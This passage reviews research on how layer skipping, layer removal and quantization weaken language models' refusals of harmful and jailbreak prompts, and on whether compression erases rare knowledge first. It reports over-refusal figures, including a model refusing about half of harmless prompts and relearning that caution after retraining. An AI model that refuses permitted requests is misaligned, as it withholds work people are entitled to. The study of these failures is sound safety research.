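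A likely reason is that layers restored only during writing come too late to affect the first token of the reply. The model predicts that token from the last position in the prompt, which it processes during prefill. Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal at that position, and Qi and colleagues found that a reply which begins with a refusal rarely turns harmful.

General caution may explain part of the improvement, since restoring layers during reading also more than doubled refusals of harmless prompts. Restoring layers in both phases brought the unsafe-response rate close to that of the full model, with less over-refusal. FlexiDepth never changes the original weights, so this is good evidence that skipping layers caused the unsafe answers.

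A model also works out what an obscure name refers to while it reads the prompt. Missing layers in this phase could affect whether the model recognises a rare danger, whether it decides to refuse, or both, and restoring all the layers at once can't show which.

### One layer at a time

Li and Harris then restored layers 17 to 32 one at a time. The unsafe-response rate on WildJailbreak started at 50.0%. Restoring layer 18 or 20 during reading reduced it to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 reduced it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 left it at 50.0%. Restoring layer 18 only during writing made no difference.

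All these rates are multiples of 1/32, so the sample was probably 32 prompts. If so, layers 18 and 20 would each have prevented nine unsafe answers, and layer 23 would have prevented one. Li and Harris tried 16 layers in three ways, for 48 comparisons on a very small sample, so the best results would probably be weaker on new prompts.

The result for layer 32 doesn't prove that the last layer is unimportant. Luo and colleagues found that FlexiDepth uses its final layers more often than its middle ones. If the router already ran layer 32 for most tokens, restoring it could change little.

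Li and Harris's probe could already detect harmfulness at layer 16. FlexiDepth cannot skip any layer before 17, so its representation of the prompt at layer 16 is the same as the full model's, and skipping can only have damaged later computation. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 still showed a clear sign of danger at layer 20 but received a harmful answer, so for these prompts at least, the model detected the harm but did not refuse.

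A single later layer seldom determined whether the model refused. When Li and Harris skipped one layer while the model was reading, six refusals became harmful answers and 170 stayed refusals. Running a layer that the model would have skipped turned one harmful answer into a refusal.

A separate detector only has to recognise harm, so it can exit early with little loss in performance. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-4B to spot harmful behaviour by AI agents. The best single-layer probe read layer 22 of 36 and scored 80.9 out of 100, compared with 79.0 at the last layer. A detector that combined several layers kept about 99% of its score when it stopped at layer 22. Layer skipping could therefore make a chat model fail to refuse harmful requests while a detector reading its middle layers still caught most of them.

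### Training the router for safety

Li and Harris built SafeDepth to recover refusals without running every layer. A router at each of the 32 layers takes into account the token, the layer and whether the model is processing input or generating output. As in FlexiDepth, small adapters replace skipped layers and the original weights stay frozen.

Training has two phases. In the first, the router learns from general conversations to save computation while keeping predictions close to the full model's. In the second, the system looks for routing changes that would have made an unsafe reply safe. It changes the decision at one layer for the whole prompt, generates a new reply, and checks whether the reply is now safe and coherent. If so, it repeats the search at that layer one token at a time. A useful change can be either running a layer or skipping it.

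For one request, let $\mathcal A$ be all the changes tested, $\mathcal W$ those that worked, and $r(c)$ the router's score for change $c$. The main part of the loss is the average over requests of

$$-\log\frac{\sum_{c\in\mathcal W}e^{r(c)}}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal A}e^{r(c)}}$$

which falls as the router gives higher scores to the changes that worked. A second term preserves routes that already give good replies, so that the router doesn't learn to refuse everything.

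SafeDepth reduced the number of unsafe responses to the 96 WildJailbreak prompts from 40 with FlexiDepth to 29 (30.21%). The evidence is stronger for the adversarial prompts that people wrote for HarmBench, because the reported rates are consistent with a larger sample of 1,600. On those prompts, the unsafe-response rate was 55.44% with FlexiDepth, 25.25% with SafeDepth and 9.00% with the full model. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts also fell, from 12% to 4%. SafeDepth therefore recovered many refusals, but the full model was still much safer on adversarial prompts.

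Some comparisons again seem to use different samples of prompts. Without the second phase of training, the unsafe-response rate on WildJailbreak was 46.8%, which is possible with 250 prompts but not with 96. SafeDepth's rates on StrongREJECT (0.92%) and plain HarmBench requests (5.72%) don't correspond to a whole number of prompts in the samples used for the other methods. The improvement appears in all five collections, but its exact size is uncertain.

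On mathematics, SafeDepth used 30% less computation than the full model and solved 66.6% of the problems, compared with the full model's 70.4%. On WildJailbreak, it used about a third more computation than the full model, again because its replies were longer.

These results are evidence against the idea that a model needs its full depth to refuse, since SafeDepth did less computation but still refused many requests that FlexiDepth answered. However, the second phase can only correct failures on topics in its training prompts. The router has to generalise from those topics to dangers that the prompts don't cover, and Li and Harris did not test how well it does this.

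### Removing layers permanently

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, using Block Influence to choose the layers. The models refused between 66% and 97% of 100 unsafe XSTest prompts before removal, and between 29% and 51% afterwards.

Performance on mathematics and function calling (writing a correctly formatted request to another program) fell far more. The safety score in the table averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of 100 harmless prompts answered. The last four columns show retention.

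| Model | Layers removed (counting from 0) | Mathematics | Function calling | Safety score | Safety score, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12, 13 of 16 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13–16, 24–26 of 28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 6, 20–22 of 24 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 8, 13 of 16 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

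The correction matters because a model that refuses everything, or nothing, still gets a safety score of 0.5. With $s_0$ for the original score, $s$ for the score after removal and $\kappa$ for the score that chance alone would give, Dhoka and colleagues calculated

$$\frac{s-\kappa}{s_0-\kappa}$$

The Llama model's original safety score of 0.83 was 0.33 above chance. The model kept 75% of that score but only 39% of the part above chance. Even after correcting for chance, safety was among the least damaged of the six abilities in the study. Chance scores are close to zero for mathematics and function calling, because guessing almost never produces a correct answer.

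The drop in refusals may overstate the danger. Dhoka and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 phrases, so a meaningless reply to an unsafe prompt could count as compliance. After removal, the Llama model produced valid JSON, a standard data format, for only 10% of the prompts that asked for it, so some of its other replies were probably broken too. The researchers did not judge whether the replies counted as compliance were harmful.

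The useful range of layer removal is also narrow. The Llama model kept at least 75% of every ability except mathematics when it lost one layer, but removing four of its 16 layers left five of the six abilities at chance. Any study of rare harms on such a small model would have to remove very few layers, or the model would show little coherent behaviour to compare.

### What a short retraining restores

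After removing layers, developers usually retrain the model briefly, a step known as healing. Dhoka and colleagues had each original model reply to prompts for several tasks, including harmful requests, and trained the shortened model on the replies. With one million tokens divided evenly between the tasks, the four shortened models recovered 96% to 104% of their original safety scores but only 15% to 38% of their mathematics scores. Refusal seems easier to relearn than mathematics, which fits the earlier evidence that a few thousand examples are enough to teach refusal.

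A model can recover its safety score even when its behaviour has changed greatly. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After healing with the even mixture, it refused 59% of harmless prompts, so it had relearned the original's excessive caution. After healing with a different mixture, which an automatic planner chose and which contained no safety examples, it refused only 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Its safety score was still 99% of the original, because the drop in refusals of harmless prompts made up for the drop in refusals of unsafe ones.

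Healing on examples of common harms could likewise restore the overall refusal rate while leaving refusals of rare harms weak. López-Ávila and colleagues found that refusal training spreads to other topics, which suggests that refusals of rare harms might recover too, but Dhoka and colleagues did not test these separately.

### Early-exit experiments from 2024

Two projects from 2024 found harmful replies after an early exit, but neither ran a language model without its late layers for the whole reply. *Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025) studied models that accept pictures as well as text. In LLaVA-1.5, a 24-layer image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a separate language model writes the reply. The team paired harmful questions with harmless pictures and took the pictures' vectors from different encoder layers.

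| Exit layer of the image encoder | Harmful replies | Accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75.4% | 24.8% |
| 9–16 | 70.0% | 47.3% |
| 17–24 | 48.5% | 74.1% |

The language model that gave the harmful replies still had all its layers. Bachu and colleagues explain that it had never been trained on vectors from these encoder layers, so its safety training did not cover them. After further safety training with such vectors, the average harmful-reply rate fell from 64.6% to 38.0%, while accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed.

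Layer skipping may also do some of its damage by giving the remaining layers vectors unlike those they received in training. When Li and Harris removed SafeDepth's adapters, which correct for this mismatch, the unsafe-response rate on WildJailbreak rose to 39.2% and accuracy on mathematics fell to 4%. Such failures can occur even if the skipped layers contain no safety mechanism.

The other project decoded text directly from early layers. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) took 169 harmful prompts that Llama 2 13B had refused and 157 that Vicuna 13B had refused, and produced new replies using each of the first five layers. The early layer affected only the start of the reply. Three people rated each reply as harmful, safe or uninformative. Harmful replies became more common, especially for Vicuna, but so did uninformative ones, and the raters often disagreed.

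In a separate experiment on 100 reworded prompts, the model showed willingness to answer 39% normally and 40% when it used the single early-exit layer with the highest rate. The figure rises to 55% if a prompt counts when exiting at any layer after layer 13 led to an answer. This supports Ghandeharioun and colleagues' conclusion that different layers block different requests. But an ordinary early-exit system exits only once per prompt, so 40% is the fairer estimate of its risk.

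### Middle layers or the last ones?

In the 32-layer Llama model, the layers just past the middle seem to matter most for safety. Restoring layer 18 or 20 prevented more unsafe answers than restoring layer 23 or 32. FlexiDepth also gave many more unsafe answers even though it tends to keep its final layers. These results are consistent with Mohammad and Bayazıt's finding that erasing the harm direction had the largest effect near the middle.

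The last few layers are harder to assess. Weng and colleagues' results suggest that these layers help write the refusal, but the model can hardly write anything without them. All four of Dhoka and colleagues' shortened models kept their final layer. Late layers may also contribute to harmful text. *DSCD* (2025), which presents a method for making models less toxic, found that the layer most associated with toxic output was the 28th in Llama-2-7B-chat and the 31st in Mistral-7B. This could help explain why restoring a layer sometimes made FlexiDepth less safe.

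If the layers just past the middle turn recognition of harm into refusal, skipping them would weaken refusals on every topic. Refusals for rare harms could still fail first because of smaller margins, even if the model recognised rare harms as early as common ones. The depth version of the hypothesis includes the further claim that the model is still recognising rare harms in the layers that compression omits, which none of these experiments tests.

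None of these studies separates common topics from rare ones either. Ghandeharioun and colleagues split their results by type of harm and found that requests involving theft or fraud got the most answers, but these are broad and familiar categories. Li and Harris used a sample of 96 prompts, so even if a tenth concerned rare harms, that would be only about ten prompts. Dhoka and colleagues published their results for every prompt, and one of their models is from the OLMo family, whose developers publish its training text. Researchers could use these results and the training text to check whether removing layers affected refusals more on rarer topics, although the study's 100 unsafe prompts probably include too few rare dangers for a firm answer.

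## Does compression erase rare knowledge first?

Premise 3 also includes the claim that compression does the most damage to rare knowledge, whichever layers hold it. The idea comes from image classifiers, where pruning hurt rare groups somewhat more than common ones. Most of the evidence from language models is against this claim, although the usual measure may overstate how well obscure facts survive compression.

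### Rare groups in image classifiers

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 image classifiers at each of several levels of weight pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories, removing half the weights lowered average accuracy from 76.7% to 75.9%. But the change in accuracy differed significantly from the average in 170 categories, and in 637 at 90% pruning. Quantization to 8 bits produced significant differences in only 119 to 144 categories, and about 50 would pass the statistical test by chance.

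They also collected the pictures for which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the unpruned networks'. Participants in an 85-person study judged that 20% of these pictures had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other pictures, and that 44% required a choice between very similar categories, again compared with 9%. Pruning therefore hurt performance on difficult pictures, and rarity is only one source of difficulty.

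Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, tested the effect of rarity more directly by pruning classifiers that decide whether a celebrity is blond. Blond men are the rare group in the data, and the false-negative rate for men measures how often the classifier misses them. The researchers emphasise the false-positive rate instead, which 95% pruning raised by 49.5% for men and only 6.3% for women. For men, that rate measures how often dark-haired men are labelled blond, and dark-haired men are not rare in the data.

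| | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training pictures | 14% | 0.85% |
| Recognised as blond before pruning | 80.9% | 37.4% |
| Recognised as blond after pruning | 73.2% | 32.1% |
| Percentage points lost | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Retention | 90% | 86% |

Retention was only a few points lower for the rare group. *Compress and Compare* (2024), which presents a tool for inspecting compressed models, also found that heavy compression hurt the rare groups in this dataset most.

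### Why researchers expected the same of language models

Badhe and colleagues explain why a language model should hold rare facts weakly. Training adjusts the weights a little for each piece of text, so the expected adjustment from a fact $f$ is proportional to how often it appears:

$$\mathbb E[\nabla \mathcal L_f] \propto p(f)$$

Training on common text can overwrite what the model learned from a few mentions of a rare fact. Models also represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. In the theory that Badhe and colleagues cite, rare features overlap the most. Rounding or pruning the weights adds noise, which should obscure the weakest signals first.

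Calibration may also put rare knowledge at risk, because many compression methods choose the new weights by minimising error on a small calibration sample of ordinary text, which is unlikely to mention any particular obscure fact. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (2026) proves that fitting this sample better can increase error on other inputs. It constructs two rounded versions of a tiny layer, both with almost no calibration error. On a new input, the version with the lower calibration error has a squared error of $s^2$, where $s$ is the gap between permitted weight values, and the other version has none. The proof shows only that such damage is possible.

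### Obscure facts usually keep a larger share

Wu and colleagues tested the expectation on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They applied eleven compression methods at various strengths, which gave 35 settings per model, and used two question sets. PopQA has about 14,000 questions generated from the public database Wikidata. They ranked these by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page and split them into equal head, middle and tail groups. Head-to-Tail has 18,171 questions about films, books, academic work and general knowledge, and ranks subjects by measures such as ratings and page traffic.

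For each group $g$, they calculated retention and subtracted the retention for all questions together, $r$. They call the result the relative retention shift:

$$\mathrm{RS}_g = 100\,(r_g - r), \qquad r_g = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{c,g}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{0,g}}$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_{0,g}$ is the original model's accuracy on the group and $\mathrm{Acc}_{c,g}$ the compressed model's. If tail facts were the first to go, the tail shift would be negative. On PopQA, it was usually positive.

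| Compression | Tail shift (points) | Head shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization (GPTQ, AWQ, OmniQuant) | Within 5.3 of zero | Within 5.3 of zero |
| Half of the weights pruned, in any position | +16.5 to +28.4 | −1.3 to −13.8 |
| Half of the weights pruned, in a fixed pattern | +22.7 to +39.5 | −3.6 to −14.4 |

Removing a moderate number of layers with ShortGPT also produced wide gaps between tail and head, up to 42.4 points in Llama, 44.6 in Qwen and 52.7 in Gemma. The gap did not depend only on the number of bits, since another 4-bit method, AQLM, produced a tail shift of +22.0 points in Llama. The tail shift exceeded the head shift in 104 of the 105 combinations of model and setting.

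The head shifts are smaller partly because of arithmetic. Overall retention is an average of the groups' retention, weighted by how many questions the original model answered correctly in each group. With $N_g$ questions in group $g$, it follows that

$$\sum_g N_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_{0,g}\,\mathrm{RS}_g = 0$$

The original Llama answered 26% of PopQA correctly and did about 30 points better on head questions than on tail questions, which implies roughly 46% and 16% respectively. Head questions therefore supply more than half of its correct answers and keep the overall figure close to their own. The difference between the tail and head shifts is more informative than either shift alone.

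Results on Head-to-Tail were less consistent. The tail shift exceeded the head shift in 82 of 105 combinations, and the head shift was negative in only 49. Tail questions had below-average retention under several quantization and layer-removal settings. The largest gaps under ShortGPT were 16 to 24 points, compared with 42 to 53 on PopQA. The near-uniform result on PopQA may therefore be partly due to its particular questions.

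### New correct answers and lucky guesses

Retention counts every correct answer the compressed model gives, including answers to questions the original model got wrong. A group with low accuracy has more wrong answers that can become right by chance. In the following invented example, compression makes the same share of correct answers wrong in both groups.

| | Well-known subjects | Obscure subjects |
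|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct before compression | 500 | 100 |
| Still correct afterwards (60%) | 300 | 60 |
| Newly correct (2% of earlier errors) | 10 | 18 |
| Retention | 62% | 78% |

The obscure group's retention is 16 points higher even though the model lost 40% of what it knew about each group. Wu and colleagues also report a loss rate, the share of originally correct answers that become wrong, which excludes answers that become correct only after compression. On PopQA, the loss rate was higher for head facts than for tail facts in 93 of 105 combinations, so newly correct answers do not explain most of that result. On Head-to-Tail, it was higher for head facts in only 48, close to an even split, so the tail's apparent advantage there may come largely from newly correct answers.

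Neither measure deals with guessing. A model that knows nothing about a person can still give the most common answer to that type of question. Badhe and colleagues give the example of predicting that someone born in 18th-century France was a peasant. Compression may leave such general habits intact while destroying specific facts. If a share $\gamma$ of a group's correct answers are guesses, and $s_G$ and $s_R$ are the shares of guesses and recalled facts that survive, then, leaving out new correct answers, retention is

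$$r = \gamma s_G + (1-\gamma)s_R$$

Suppose 60 of the correct answers in each group above are guesses, and 90% of guesses survive compression. If half of the recalled facts about well-known subjects survive, that group retains 55% of its correct answers. If only 30% of the recalled facts about obscure subjects survive, that group still retains 66%, because most of its correct answers are guesses. Rare knowledge would then be more fragile, as premise 3 claims, but it would appear less fragile when measured by either retention or the loss rate.

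A model that answers only 16% of tail questions correctly may also be answering the ones it learned best, while its correct head answers include many borderline cases. Page views measure how many people look up a subject, so a rarely visited subject can still appear many times in the training text.

Research on uncertainty indirectly supports this idea. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* tested 50 quantized models for social bias and found that uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared a small reasoning model with its 3-bit version on mathematics problems. The change in each next-token prediction had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original model's uncertainty at that point. If facts behave the same way, whether an answer survives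 compression depends more on the model's confidence in it than on how famous the subject is.

A fairer test would first replace each subject's name with an invented one and discard the questions that the model still answers correctly. It would then compare head and tail facts that the original model recalled with equal confidence. If the tail facts survived compression at least as well as the head facts, rarity itself would not be making them fragile. Repeating the comparison without matching for confidence would show whether rare facts are more fragile because the model recalls them less confidently.

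### The texts that quantization damages most

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, studied 10,000 web documents instead of questions. They measured how much quantization to 3 or 4 bits worsened the predictions of four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For a document $x$ of $T$ tokens, the quantization error is

$$e(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\tilde p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

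where $p$ is the original model's probability for each token and $\tilde p$ the quantized model's. Different methods mostly damaged the same documents, with an average correlation of 0.82 across 50 pairs of methods. The pairs included NormalFloat, which does not use calibration text, so a poor choice of calibration text is probably not the main reason some documents suffer.

Compression harmed predictions less for documents that the original model predicted poorly. In Llama3-70B with 3-bit AWQ, the average error was 0.14 for documents whose tokens typically had a probability below 2%, and 0.67 for those whose tokens typically had a probability above 37%. With 3-bit GPTQ, the errors were 0.30 and 1.00. But text can be hard to predict without being about a rare topic (a list of serial numbers, for example), and if a model already predicts a document badly, its predictions have less room to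 get worse.

Chang and colleagues also tested 3-bit versions of a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on PopQA. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for subjects of middling to fairly high popularity. It fell least for the most obscure and most famous subjects. These are absolute losses, so low starting accuracy could explain the small drop for obscure subjects. The groups at the two extremes were also small, with 112 and 133 questions.

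The layer-by-layer results are relevant to the other half of premise 3, the claim about late computation. Chang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the 1,000 documents with the largest errors. In the 40-layer Mistral model, predictions for these documents stayed poor until about layer 36 and then improved sharply, while other documents depended less on the last layers. Text that needs late computation is therefore more fragile under quantization, as the hypothesis assumes. However, the affected documents were not noticeably rare. They covered all 24 topics in a standard classification, with no topic above 12%, and the researchers found nothing unusual in the examples they read.

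Rounding the late layers' own weights caused little of the damage. On the worst-affected documents, the Mistral model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 5.60 at full precision and 8.67 at 3 bits. Restoring the last seven layers to 16 bits reduced this only to 8.05, while replacing the MLP outputs in the upper half with those from the full-precision model reduced it to 6.05. Errors apparently build up over many layers, so the last layers receive inaccurate inputs. If refusals fail in the same way, keeping only the final layers at full precision would not protect them much.

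Chang and colleagues trace the errors to the size of the vectors in the residual stream. The worst-affected documents had smaller vectors, with fewer extreme values. The normalisation step before each MLP shrinks extreme values, so vectors without them come out relatively large, and a larger input amplifies the effect of rounding errors in the weights. This mechanism does not depend directly on how rare a topic is.

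### Larger models

Most of these tests used models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and research on scale gives mixed signals about larger ones. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how error grows through a model:

$$R_{\ell+1} \approx G_\ell R_\ell + Q_\ell$$

Here $R_\ell$ is the error relative to the signal when it reaches layer $\ell$, $G_\ell$ is how much the layer amplifies this incoming error, and $Q_\ell$ is the new error the layer adds. In the Qwen3 family, larger models added less new error at most layers. Their middle layers also mostly did not amplify incoming error, unlike those of smaller models.

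Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that a larger share of the damage from compressing important attention heads (separate units within the attention modules) tended to reach the output in larger models. They gave models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model has to retrieve "Mary" from earlier in the text. A few attention heads do most of this retrieval. The researchers rounded those heads' weights to 4 bits and compared $D$, the loss in the heads' own contribution to the right answer, with $H$, the loss that reached the output. The ratio $H/D$ rose from 0.55 in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters to 0.91 in one with 12 billion, with some variation in between.

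In the small model, other components made up for nearly half of the damage. Some heads normally suppress the score of a name the model is about to repeat, and they suppressed it less when the retrieved signal weakened. The larger model had less of this suppression to reduce. The two findings are compatible, because a larger model could suffer less damage overall but repair a smaller share of it. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues tested names that appear in the prompt, not facts stored in the weights, so their results do not show whether rare facts have less backup than common ones.

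### Forgotten facts and failed retrieval

A compressed model can give a wrong answer because the fact is gone or because the model no longer retrieves it. In *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested chat models on trivia questions with and without a document containing the relevant information. Without the document, pruning 30 to 35% of the weights reduced performance by more than 5%, even though perplexity hardly changed until pruning reached 45 to 60%. With the document, models with half or more of their weights pruned still answered well. Pruning had damaged the models' use of stored facts much more than their ability to read. But this test cannot show whether the facts were gone or the models failed to retrieve them, because the document would help equally in either case.

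In *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2024) compared two repairs to try to tell whether compression erases knowledge or only makes it harder to retrieve. One repair adds a trained sequence of vectors before the user's text and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They argue that if this restores an answer, the knowledge must still have been in the model. The other, LoRA, trains a small set of additional weights, which could in principle store lost knowledge again.

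| 3-bit Llama-7B | World-knowledge questions | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 50.6% | 57.6% |
| Best result with LoRA | 50.8% | 58.1% |
| Trained prompts, chosen for each input | 52.2% | 58.8% |

Hoang and colleagues conclude that compression mostly displaces knowledge rather than erasing it, but the evidence is thin. The best repairs improved the average score by only about 1 point after quantization and 0.37 points after pruning. LoRA was trained on general text that may not have contained the missing facts, so its weak result does not show that the facts were still in the model. A trained prompt might also improve an uncompressed model, in which case part of the gain would not be recovered knowledge.

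The cases are clearer in mathematics, where a model sometimes writes down the right answer and then abandons it. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* reports that 3-bit AWQ increased such errors from 19 to 139 on a set of 500 problems. Those 139 were more than half of the quantized model's errors.

Quantized models can fail in two ways, and the strength of compression probably determines which dominates. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models whose computations still work but carry less precise information from models in which essential components stop functioning. It suggests that repairing the second kind of failure requires rebuilding parts of the model. Wu and colleagues' 2-bit GPTQ version of Llama, which answered only about 1% of PopQA correctly, looks like an example of the second kind. Because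 that model has lost nearly everything, it can't be used to tell which facts compression erases first.

### Warnings that depend on a rare fact

Unlike most refusals, a correct warning about an obscure drug interaction depends on a rare fact. The results on PopQA suggest that compression adds fewer new errors on obscure subjects than on well-known ones, mainly because the model answered so few questions about the obscure ones correctly before compression. When Wu and colleagues removed 5% of Llama's layers, the model lost 19% of its correct answers about the least popular subjects and 38 to 40% of those about moderately and highly popular ones.

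These figures can go into the earlier formula for safe replies, $S = k + (1-k)q$, where $k$ is the chance that the model recalls the fact and $q$ is the chance that it is cautious when it does not. Suppose Llama recalled facts about drugs as often as it recalls PopQA facts (roughly 16% for obscure subjects and 46% for well-known ones) and was cautious half the time when it did not. Layer removal would then reduce safe replies from 58% to 56% for obscure drugs and from 73% to 64% for well-known ones. The compressed model would still be less safe on obscure drugs, but nearly all of its unsafe replies about them would have occurred before compression too. PopQA does not test medical warnings, so the real numbers could differ a lot, but Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open models failed to identify about 60% of rare diseases, even with the patient's symptoms in the prompt.

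It matters whether a model becomes less confident about the facts it has lost. Wu and colleagues measured confidence from the probability of each answer, rescaled so that about half of the answers with a confidence of 0.5 are correct. After 4-bit GPTQ, Llama's median confidence in its newly wrong PopQA answers was 0.50 for tail facts and 0.60 for head facts. This difference did not hold generally. Confidence was higher for lost head facts in only 55 of the 105 combinations of model and setting on PopQA, and in 78 on Head-to-Tail.

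A system that withheld low-confidence answers would therefore miss many of the new errors. Even severe compression does not reliably lower confidence. Accuracy collapsed with both 2-bit GPTQ and 2-bit OmniQuant, but median confidence in newly wrong answers fell to about 0.03 with GPTQ and stayed around 0.4 with OmniQuant.

Giving the model a drug reference to read would help whether it had lost its knowledge of the interaction or only failed to retrieve it. Jaiswal and colleagues' results suggest that even heavily pruned models could use such a reference. In their tests, though, compression weakened the handling of long texts more than short ones, so a short entry on the drug would be safer than a whole manual.

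## Quantization and refusals

Quantization removes no layers, so it is a better test of whether refusals of rare harms are weak than of whether they depend on late layers. In audits published in 2026, its effect on refusals in general ranged from very large losses to modest gains. Some of this variation comes from how researchers counted refusals, and some from differences between individual quantized models.

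### Rounding a safety-trained weight

Suppose the weights in one group range from −0.075 to 0.075. Four bits allow 16 values, so the permitted values are 0.01 apart, and each weight takes the nearest one. With $s$ for the size of this step, and leaving out a constant offset, a weight $w$ becomes

$$\hat w = s\cdot\mathrm{round}(w/s)$$

No weight moves by more than half a step, or 0.005.

Suppose safety training had moved a weight by 0.002. The stored value changes only if that move took the weight past the midpoint between two permitted values. The midpoints are also 0.01 apart, so this happens to about one weight in five (0.002 divided by 0.01). Those stored values change by a full step of 0.01, and the other four in five don't change at all. The average change across many weights is therefore 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, the same as before rounding.

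Quantization preserves the average better when a behaviour depends on more weights. If a behaviour depends on the total change in 10,000 weights, about 2,000 of them jump, give or take 40, so the typical error in the total is about 2%. If it depends on 25 weights, about five jump, give or take two, and the typical error is 40%. Refusals of a rare harm could be fragile for this reason if safety training had stored them in a few weights that other refusals don't use. But refusals of different harms seem to share much of their mechanism, so many of them probably benefit from the averaging.

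At 8 bits, the same range has 256 permitted values about 0.0006 apart. A change of 0.002 covers more than three steps, so rounding preserves nearly all of it. *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in quantized models, says that as a general rule the typical rounding error doubles with each bit removed.

### How the error builds up

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so its rounding error stays there too. If $e_k$ is the difference between what layer $k$ adds in the quantized model and what it adds in the original, then

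$$\hat h_\ell = h_\ell + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} e_k$$

The errors are not independent, because each layer also has to work from inputs that earlier layers have already distorted.

*RDQ* (Singh, 2026) measured this drift in LLaMA-3-8B. With plain 3-bit rounding, the drift grew roughly exponentially over the model's 32 layers. Across several quantization methods, total drift correlated with the logarithm of perplexity at 0.999.

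Most quantization methods choose the rounded weights of each layer as if its inputs were exact. Singh instead quantized the layers in order and fitted each one to the distorted inputs it would receive. At 3 bits, this gave a perplexity of 7.55, compared with 14.09 for plain rounding and 5.56 for the original model. The size of the gain is uncertain because some of the paper's numbers conflict; for example, one intermediate result has the same value for two different models. Singh measured only the prediction of ordinary text, not refusals.

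Quantization removes no layers, but its errors accumulate, which puts later computation at a disadvantage. In the 40-layer Mistral model that Chang and colleagues studied, the quantized model's intermediate predictions on the worst-affected documents did not clearly diverge from the original's until layer 33. However, accumulated error would weaken refusals of rare harms more than refusals of common ones only if the model recognised rare harms later.

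Errors in early layers may matter more for an obscure name. Zhou, Cao and colleagues studied facts that Llama-3.1-8B recalled correctly at full precision but not at 4 bits. When they copied accurate activations into the early layers at the last token of the subject's name, the probability of the right answer recovered considerably. This had no effect at 2 bits, where the later layers no longer worked. So a 4-bit model can go wrong while processing a name, but the experiment did not compare obscure names with famous ones.

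### Stable quality, fewer refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a quantized model that still writes well also refuses as before. The audit covered 51 combinations of model and format, including six baselines, with models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, the quality score rose or fell by no more than 2 points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points.

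The losses depended heavily on the format. In the table, formats starting with Q come from llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and the digit is the approximate number of bits. AWQ and GPTQ are 4-bit methods that use a calibration sample. The last column gives the largest change in refusals, as judged by a language model.

| Format | Combinations tested | Stable quality but far fewer refusals | Largest change in refusals (points) |
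|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0, Q6_K, Q5_K_M, Q4_K_M | 22 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The number of bits clearly doesn't explain the pattern, since Q4_K_M hardly changed refusals while AWQ and GPTQ changed them enormously.

The largest losses, of 62 and 68 points, need some caution. They were in a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters, and its quality score rose by more than 8 points after quantization. A rise that large suggests that the replies changed a good deal, so "stable" is too strong a description. The 68-point loss is also larger than any change the judge recorded for GPTQ. Losses in the larger models were smaller but still serious, at 21 to 23 points in Llama-3.2-3B and 12 to 16 points in Mistral-7B.

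Kadadekar then examined the internals of 17 of the models for a sign that would have predicted the losses. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was also true in the models that kept their refusals. The refusal direction hardly changed, with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.97 in every quantized model.

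### What an unchanged direction can hide

A cosine similarity of 0.97 still allows a rotation of about 14 degrees. Two estimates of the same direction also differ by chance, because each comes from a limited number of prompts. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, derived how closely two such estimates should agree if nothing has changed:

$$\mathbb E[\cos]\approx\frac{1}{1+4/\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

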